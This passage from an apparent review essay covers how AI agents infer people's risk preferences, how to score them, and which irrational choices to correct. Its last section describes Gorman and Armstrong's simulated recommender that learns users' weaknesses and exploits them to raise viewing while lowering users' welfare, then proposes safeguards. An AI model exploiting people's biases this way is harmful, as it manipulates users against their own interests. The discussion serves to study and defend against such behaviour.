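Ellis and Huang put each person's choices in the agent's prompt. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tried changing the model itself. They generated choices from six known utility functions, including a version of prospect theory with a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25, and tried to make small open models choose the same way.

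Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not help, but training on the choices did. After training with DPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched the prospect theory target on 92.6% of new choices. Someone who knew the target function exactly would have scored only 94.7%, because the target's choices included random error. Claude Opus 4.5 could learn from two choices in a prompt, so prompting probably failed here because Wang and colleagues used small models.

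Models trained to take different attitudes to gambles carried those attitudes over only partly to other kinds of risk. On a questionnaire about five areas of life, they differed most on financial risks and much less on health, recreation, ethics and social life. This need not be a fault, since a cautious investor may enjoy rock climbing. But a designer can't assume that training on gambles will prepare an agent to make someone's medical decisions.

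Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tried to infer attitudes to risk from short descriptions of 400 people invented by a language model. Llama 3 8B classified 94.5% of the women as risk-averse, but 24.5% of the men. Training on labels produced this way moved the models' fitted parameters in the intended directions. But for people described as averse to risk in both gains and losses, Llama's loss-aversion coefficient rose only from 0.32 to 0.55. A coefficient below 1 means that losses count for less than gains, which is the opposite of loss aversion.

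Neither the training nor the test used real people's choices. An agent built this way would also treat a customer's gender as strong evidence of how much risk they want, though a few of the customer's own choices would be better evidence.

### What language models assume about people

An agent that knows little about a person must rely on assumptions about people in general. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) examined these assumptions in models from 2024, using 9,831 problems from choices13k. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the higher average payoff. For people's real choices, the correlation was 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions came closer to the human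 choices. Some of the gap must reflect the careless answers that Thomas and colleagues found in this dataset.

Liu, Geng and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from a person's choices to their preferences. The models compared 47 choices between bundles of sweets by how strongly each one showed that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's rankings at 0.97, because people also assume that others choose rationally. An agent can therefore interpret someone's choices as a thoughtful person would and still mistake an error for a preference.

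Later models show the same tendency in some tests. In one game, each player picks a number, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, such as two thirds. If the average is 36, the target is 24, and a player who expects everyone to reason down to 0 will lose. Models often play "too smart" in this way against people, according to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*. PsyPost's *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* reports that the five models tested included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models stood in for people in business experiments and reproduced the human errors in a weaker form. When forecasting demand in a stable market, GPT-4 overreacted to new figures, but its overreaction was little more than a quarter as strong as people's.

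Most of the 2026 studies instead test what models choose for themselves. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose almost entirely by average payoff, and no leading model's choices correlated with people's above 0.42. The difference between models and people is probably larger than usual here, because people depart strongly from average payoffs on this kind of gamble. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless told otherwise.

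*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) traced the trend towards average payoffs through OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 valued a 50% chance of 20 tokens at about 7.6 tokens, while GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.5, which the paper counts as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. Bini and colleagues (2026) report a different pattern, in which more advanced models answered more like people on questions of preference and more rationally on questions of belief. The trend may therefore depend on the task as well as the model.

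A model's own choices don't show what it would predict for a person, but they matter if an agent that has little information about a user does what it would do by default. A cautious user would then get more gambles than they want. The default can also depend on the agent's role. An early study, *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024), found that GPT-4's attitude to losses shifted differently when it played a person of a given age than when it advised a person of that age. Designers should therefore test an agent in the role it will have.

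The setting of a choice also affects what AI models choose. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4, choose between standard and premium products. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested a treat or a curated shop as when it suggested a routine purchase. People's choices shift in the same direction, but the weights the models gave to price and quality both changed as a theory of human choice predicts in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. A shopping agent could therefore spend more of someone's money because of how a web page presents a product, even if it has learned that person's tastes correctly.

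### Full marks for copying a mistake

A match rate treats whatever the person chose as the right answer. Suppose someone values a 50% chance of $100 at $35 and a 60% chance at $45. They make five choices:

1. Offered $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100, they take the $40.
2. Offered $30 or the same gamble, they take the gamble.
3. Offered $45 or the gamble, they take the $45.
4. Offered $20 or the gamble, they take the gamble.
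5. Offered a 60% chance of $100 or a 50% chance of $100, they misread the odds and take the 50% chance.

The 50% chance in the last choice is a dominated option. The table compares four agents that make the same five choices for this person.

| Agent | Match rate | Average winnings | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies all five choices | 100% | $235 | $190 |
| Copies the first four and takes the 60% chance | 80% | $245 | $200 |
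| Gambles in choice 1 and copies the rest | 80% | $245 | $185 |
| Always takes the higher average payoff | 40% | $260 | $185 |

The agent that corrects the misreading serves the person best, but it loses a fifth of its marks for doing so. This gives it the same score as an agent that gets a real preference wrong and copies the misreading. Average winnings don't distinguish these two agents either, and are highest for the agent that ignores the person's dislike of risk. The best agent ranks first only in the last column, which can't be filled in without knowing what the gambles are worth to the person.

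Designers can fix part of this problem without that knowledge by scoring dominated options separately. The agent that corrects the misreading then matches all four ordinary choices and avoids the dominated one, while the agent it tied with matches three and copies the mistake. This works only for choices that are errors whatever a person's tastes, so designers can't use it to decide how to score Allais-type choices.

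The issue was probably small in Ellis and Huang's experiment, where the agent with past choices matched 99% of answers to the easy problems, which included dominated options. It would be much larger in choices13k, where people took dominated options more often.

### Four ways to score an agent

Predicting choices is one of four measures that designers could use.

| Measure | Data needed | How it can mislead |
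|---|---|---|
| Predicting choices | New choices by the same people | Rewards an agent for copying errors |
| Recovering a reward the researcher set | Choices by simulated people, or by participants with an assigned goal | Real wants and errors may be different |
| Approval after reflection | People's later judgements of specific decisions | People can be persuaded, or defend a choice that wasn't theirs |
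| Later outcomes | Random assignment to agents, then follow-up | Luck hides differences, and the outcome may not be what the person cares about |

Prediction is the easiest test to run, because it works with existing records. *Personalized Decision Modeling* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied it to real decisions about travel and vaccination. The paper's system beat the best alternative by at least 6.5% on the F1 score, which measures how well a model finds the people who make a given choice without wrongly including others. That test suits a health service that wants to know how many doses to order. But if someone refuses a vaccine because of a false belief about its side effects, the test would give full marks both to a system that predicts the refusal and to an agent that declines the appointment for them.

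When researchers set the reward themselves, they can measure how much reward an agent's decisions lose, as in the last column of the table of agents, instead of counting how often they match the person's choices. The agent then gains nothing by copying the person's errors. Wang and colleagues knew their target functions, and Noti knew the payoffs hidden from each method. A simulated person may follow exactly the formula that the method assumes, which makes the method look better than it is. With real participants, researchers could ask people to choose for a client whose valuations are stated, though people may err differently for a client than for themselves.

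To measure approval, a researcher could show the person choice 5 again the next day and ask which option they would want. Showing the odds side by side should clear up any misreading. The researcher should not reveal which option the person had picked, because people in Wu's experiment usually defended choices they had not made. Explanations from the agent are also risky, because "this pays more on average" is an easy argument to make and may persuade someone who would still prefer the certain $40.

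Asking people about specific decisions also avoids relying on their overall judgment of an agent, which was little better than chance in Ellis and Huang's experiment. Researchers could save effort by asking mainly about decisions where the agent and the person disagree, which would have been about a quarter of the decisions in that experiment. They would also need to check a sample of the decisions where the two agree, since the agent may have copied the person's mistakes.

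Later outcomes show how an agent's decisions affect people's lives, but luck makes those effects slow to measure. If one agent always took a 60% chance of $100 and another always took a 50% chance, and each user faced the choice once, researchers would need nearly 400 users per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers also have to choose which outcome to measure. Measuring money would favour an agent that always takes the higher average payoff, even for users who would gladly give up some money for certainty. Counting how many users stay with the agent would partly measure habit, as it does for recommender systems.

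## Which departures from rationality a system should correct

An agent that corrects people's choices has to know which of them are mistakes. An experiment can show that people depart from expected utility, but not that they want to follow it. Consider four people:

- One pays too much for electricity after misreading a complicated list of tariffs.
- One smokes while wishing to quit.
- One refuses a coin flip to win or lose $50, because losing feels worse than winning feels good.
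- One makes the choices that Allais described, thinks them over and stands by them.

The tariff is the easiest case. In some energy markets, rival suppliers sell exactly the same product at different prices, so a more expensive tariff is a dominated option. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reject most attempts to separate people's mistakes from their preferences, but even they accept that customers want to pay less for the same electricity.

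Refusing the coin flip is consistent with expected utility theory, which allows for caution, but only a little when the sums are small. Someone with $50,000 whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth would risk losing $50 for an equal chance of winning about $50.05. Tversky and Kahneman's students wanted about $101 to take the same risk. The extra $51 might reflect an error or a real dislike of losing.

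Finding that two choices are inconsistent doesn't show which one is wrong. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who received a mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups would go home with either a mug or money, so the wording is a poor reason to value the mug twice as highly. The mistake could be that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low.

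### Removing the errors

Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this "preference purification". It is appealing because it could correct people's errors while respecting their own judgement of what is good for them.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker turned the idea into a calculation. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only survey answers that contradict one another. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, then removes the loss aversion and the distortion of probabilities, which leaves an expected utility model of the patient.

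An AI agent could do the same with someone's past choices. For a person with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, a coin flip that wins $15 or loses $10 has a subjective value of about −3.2. After the correction, the value is about +1.6, so the agent would accept a bet that the person would refuse.

Infante and colleagues object that nobody has shown where the error is. They discuss a version of Allais's choices with two situations:

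- **Situation 1:** $500,000 for certain (gamble 1), or a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing (gamble 2).
- **Situation 2:** an 11% chance of $500,000 (gamble 3), or a 10% chance of $2,500,000 (gamble 4).

Many people choose gambles 1 and 4, but expected utility requires either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. Prospect theory can explain this pattern by the way it weights probabilities. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, lowering a probability from 100% to 99% reduces its weight by 0.088, while lowering it from 11% to 10% reduces its weight by only 0.009. The correction makes both reductions 0.01, as if the person had misjudged the odds. But someone who has just read that the chance is 1% would say 1% if asked. Infante and colleagues conclude that expected utility is a fair approximation to people's choices, but not to the reasoning behind them. A departure from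 expected utility therefore doesn't show that the person reasoned badly.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who built a leading version of expected utility theory, chose gambles 1 and 4 himself. Savage then rewrote them as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | 0 | $500,000 | 0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
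| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 | 0 |

In each situation, tickets 12–100 pay the same under both gambles. Savage ignored them, which made the two situations identical, and decided that a sure $500,000 was better than a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and called his original preference for gamble 4 an error.

Another person could use the same table to switch from gamble 1 to gamble 2. A third could keep both original choices because they would find it far more painful to draw ticket 1 after giving up a certain fortune than to lose a bet they expected to lose. Savage's reflection was a reasonable way to reach consistency, but an agent has no basis for assuming its user would reflect the same way.

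### Whether there is a preference to recover

Infante and colleagues also doubt that error-free preferences exist in such cases. They describe Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, reasoning and self-control. The SuperReasoner cares about both health and pleasure, and there may be no fact that settles how to weigh them. The SuperReasoner could therefore also choose by prominence without making an error in reasoning. Purification assumes that Joe has an inner rational agent with a definite ranking of the options, and they see no psychological evidence for one.

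Hausman replied that ordinary facts about Joe can settle the question. If Joe generally cares about health and appearance and deeply regrets the occasional sugar binge, fruit serves what matters most to Joe. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer that regret also depends on the setting. Joe regrets the cake in front of a mirror, but might have regretted having to eat the fruit after coming to the cafeteria with too little money for cake. Asking which Joe is the true one doesn't help, because the answer may also depend on where Joe is.

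Their argument is strong for an occasional slice of cake, which a person could plausibly regret either eating or declining. It is weaker for a smoker who wants to quit in almost every situation except when a cigarette is within reach.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defence of purification, based on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how the person reasons. This answers the complaint about psychology, because purification then does not require an inner agent. However, Savage's table shows that people can often make their attitudes fit together in several ways.

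Infante and colleagues do allow the doctor to use the corrected model, because the doctor has to decide something and a consistent model makes that possible. They call this "regularisation" and ask only that nobody present the result as the patient's true preference. An AI agent could follow the same rule by telling the user which decisions rest on a correction and letting the user reverse them.

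Sugden's alternative is to judge policies by the opportunities they give people, whatever preferences lie behind their choices. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that this alternative has its own limitations. One limitation is particularly relevant to an AI agent, which can keep options open for its user but has to pick one when it books a flight.

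### Counting only some choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank options using only a person's choices, without making claims about hidden preferences. Roughly, they rank one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choices conflict, they leave the two options unranked. They prove that, under weak assumptions, these rankings never form a cycle, so a planner can use them.

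Bernheim and Rangel suggest leaving out "suspect" choices, which people make without properly taking in their options, when inferring what people want. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This is not evidence that they want to be hit by a car. They define a mistake as a suspect choice that conflicts with choices made in better conditions.

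They apply this to addiction. Citing evidence from neuroscience, they argue that repeated drug use damages the brain's forecasts of how rewarding the drug will be, and that this damage shows when the person encounters cues associated with the drug. They would therefore rely on choices made away from such cues. For a smoker, that means giving weight to a clinic appointment booked in advance and ignoring a packet of cigarettes bought after seeing a display.

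Bob, the smoker who would refuse even a fully effective treatment, is a harder case. If he smokes in every setting, the method has no conflicting choice to use. One could also argue that he does prefer smoking and is merely wrong about wanting to quit. Evidence about his beliefs would help. If Bob refuses treatment because he is certain it will fail, an assistant can offer evidence that it works and see whether he changes course. If he understands the risks, expects treatment to work and never takes even an easy step towards quitting, the case for treating his smoking as a mistake is much weaker.

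A bias present in every situation can also mislead the method. Suppose an app always lists the cheapest tariff last and a customer never scrolls that far. The customer then always chooses a more expensive tariff, and Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks it above the cheapest one. They could exclude these choices by showing that the customer never saw the cheapest tariff, but that requires some account of how attention works. Manzini and Mariotti, in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue for starting from a model of how people choose. This would supply that account, but the rankings would then depend on the model.

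Bernheim and Rangel also admit that choices alone can't resolve ordinary conflicts between what people plan and what they later choose. If someone plans to work tomorrow and then rests, one observer may trust the plan because the person made it away from temptation, while another may trust the later choice because people feel the value of rest only when they are tired. Asking the person which choice should count doesn't settle it, because they must answer in advance, which is again the planner's point of view.

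Their criterion can leave many options unranked. An agent that can ask questions can still act on the rankings that exist, and it can use the gaps to decide what to ask the user.

### Biases as sensible shortcuts

Resource rationality instead explains biases as consequences of deciding as well as possible with limited time, memory and attention. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) gives the example of focusing on extreme events, which biases a person's estimate of what a gamble is worth but makes estimates based on a few imagined outcomes vary less.

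For instance, a bet offers a 99% chance of winning $5 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000, so on average it loses $5.05. Someone who judges the bet by imagining three outcomes, each drawn at those odds, will miss the large loss 97% of the time and accept. Someone who always thinks of the worst outcome will refuse, which is the better decision. The same habit would lead them to refuse if the possible loss were only $400, although that bet gains $0.95 on average.

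Explaining a shortcut this way doesn't mean that a system should copy it. A program can easily calculate the average, so it doesn't need the shortcut. If the person refuses the second bet only because the average is hard to work out, the program can help by showing it. If they would still refuse after seeing it, the refusal looks more like a preference.

Researchers who explain a bias by people's limited mental resources have to specify the limit in advance and test what follows. Otherwise, critics can object that almost any behaviour looks sensible if a researcher is free to invent a mental limit that explains it. A bias that saves effort should usually shrink when people have more time or a clearer display. If someone still makes Allais's choices after studying Savage's table, saving effort is a poor explanation for those choices.

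Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that such assumptions may help a system separate people's wants from their errors, which it cannot do from behaviour alone. They like the approach because it treats people as broadly rational while allowing for mistakes, and gives more weight to decisions people have thought about longer.

### Helping without a complete ranking

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether preferences should be the target at all. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that some values have no common scale. Someone might be unable to rank staying poor in a democracy against moving to a rich country without political freedom.

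Defenders of expected utility reply that gaps like this make people exploitable. Suppose A− is the same as A but with slightly less money. A person who can't rank B against either of them might swap A for B and then B for A−, and end up worse off. But the person can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one they have already given up, which rules out A− once they have given up A.

The most extensive argument of this kind first rules out gaps in people's preferences, then uses that result to defend the rule that Allais's choices break. If gaps are allowed, the argument for that rule is also weaker.

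Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should follow an ideal of good assistance. It would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, give information about hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, and let the user's values develop without manipulating them. It would still learn the user's preferences but would not treat satisfying them as its whole purpose.

Whoever defines good assistance could impose their own values on users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer this worry by arguing that everyone affected should negotiate the standard, and that developers already train models on judgements of qualities such as helpfulness. Developers do train models this way, but they mostly set the standards themselves, which makes the worry more pressing.

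### When to correct, ask or leave alone

These positions disagree about what a preference is, but they point to similar conduct in the four cases.

| Case | What the system should do | What should change its approach |
|---|---|---|
| Overpriced tariff | Switch, if it has authority to do so, or point out the cheaper tariff | The person values something else about the supplier |
| Smoking while wishing to quit | Support the plan to quit and avoid offering cigarettes | The person gives up the plan when not craving a cigarette |
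| Refusing a bet | Respect the refusal | The person accepts after seeing the bet described differently |
| Allais's choices | Follow both choices | The person revises one after seeing Savage's table |

An agent that makes many small decisions should interpret the refused bet more carefully. Suppose someone refuses a coin flip that wins $75 or loses $50. Over 20 such flips, the average gain is $250 and the chance of losing money overall is about 13%. A person who dislikes each flip might like all 20 together, so the agent should ask about the whole series before it starts refusing every flip.

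The wording of a question can change the answer, as it did with the mugs, so an agent should try more than one neutral wording when the stakes justify it. If the answer changes with the wording, the agent shouldn't pick the wording that produces the answer it expected.

### How knowledge of biases can be misused

A system that can recognise people's errors can also profit from them. Gorman and Armstrong argue that this makes it dangerous to teach systems about human biases before they know what people want. Their reasoning runs as follows:

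1. Designers can't write down everything people want, so the system has to learn it.
2. Learning about people's wants or biases also helps the system predict their behaviour, and therefore influence them.
3. Designers will need trial and error to find the right normative assumptions, so the system may gain this influence before it has the right goal.
4. A system with the wrong goal that knows only what people want has to offer them something of value. One that knows only their biases has to exploit them.

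They conclude that it is better to learn values directly than to learn biases first and then work out values from behaviour. This challenges the method of Shah, Reddy and their colleagues, who learned people's errors from tasks with known rewards.

Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the danger with a simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos each day. Five features of each video concern the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline. Another five concern irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches the whole video is

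P = e^(−d² − t²)

where d is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and t is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. Watching is worth 10 − 100d² to the user, compared with 0 for doing something else.

For example, a video with d² = 0.05 and t² = 0.70 is worth +5, but the user finishes it only 47% of the time. One with d² = 0.15 and t² = 0.10 is worth −5, and the user finishes it 78% of the time. A recommender that maximises completions will show the second video.

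Across 150 simulated users, a recommender with this goal and full knowledge of the user got its videos watched about 77% of the time, and the user's average reward was about −2.4. A recommender that chose the video the user would most prefer got its videos watched 46% of the time, and the user's average reward was about +3.

Three recommenders began without full knowledge of the user, and all aimed to get videos watched. The one that knew only the user's irrationalities did the most harm at first, the one that knew only the user's preferences did the least, and the one that knew neither fell between them. As they learned what they lacked, all three moved towards −2.4, so the first became less harmful and the second more harmful. Knowing only people's irrationalities was therefore worse than knowing nothing or everything, but knowing only their preferences was better than knowing everything.

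The simulation supports the warning about bad goals better than the advice to avoid learning biases. The recommender that started with no knowledge learned people's weaknesses just from what they watched. Keeping psychological research away from a recommender that maximises viewing would therefore only delay the harm. Learning values "directly" is also difficult, because what people say they want is biased too.

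It is also too optimistic to claim that a system that knows only what people want must offer them value, because it can threaten to take away what they care about. The test left this possibility out because the simulated recommender could only offer videos.

The argument about development is more convincing. After the first step of the known-reward method, a system has a model of people's errors and no knowledge of what they want elsewhere, which is the worst starting point in the simulation. This does no harm if the system is only analysing data, but it could if the system is already choosing what people see. Several safeguards follow:

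- **Learn before acting.** Designers should finish both steps, and test the inferred wants, before the system makes decisions that affect people.
- **Separate inference from persuasion.** The part that interprets past choices can use the model of biases. The part that selects options should receive only the inferred wants, and designers should not reward it for clicks or purchases, because it would then learn the biases again.
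- **Compare versions.** Designers can run the system with and without its model of biases. If adding the model raises sales or viewing but lowers people's considered ratings, the system is probably exploiting them.
- **Protect records of weaknesses.** Gorman and Armstrong argue that knowledge of irrationalities is dangerous in the same way as sensitive data about health or race. Companies should limit who can use it, and for what.

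Old records need protection too, because a better model may extract more from them. In another version of the simulation, the recommender learned one of the user's ten preference or weakness scores each time the user rejected a video. At first it performed as badly as the recommender with no knowledge, but it soon came close to the one with full knowledge. Gorman and Armstrong warn that a system could improve this much suddenly if it had stored the data before learning how to interpret it. A company that upgrades its model should therefore repeat its safety tests before giving the new model years of old logs, even if the previous model used the same logs without causing harm.
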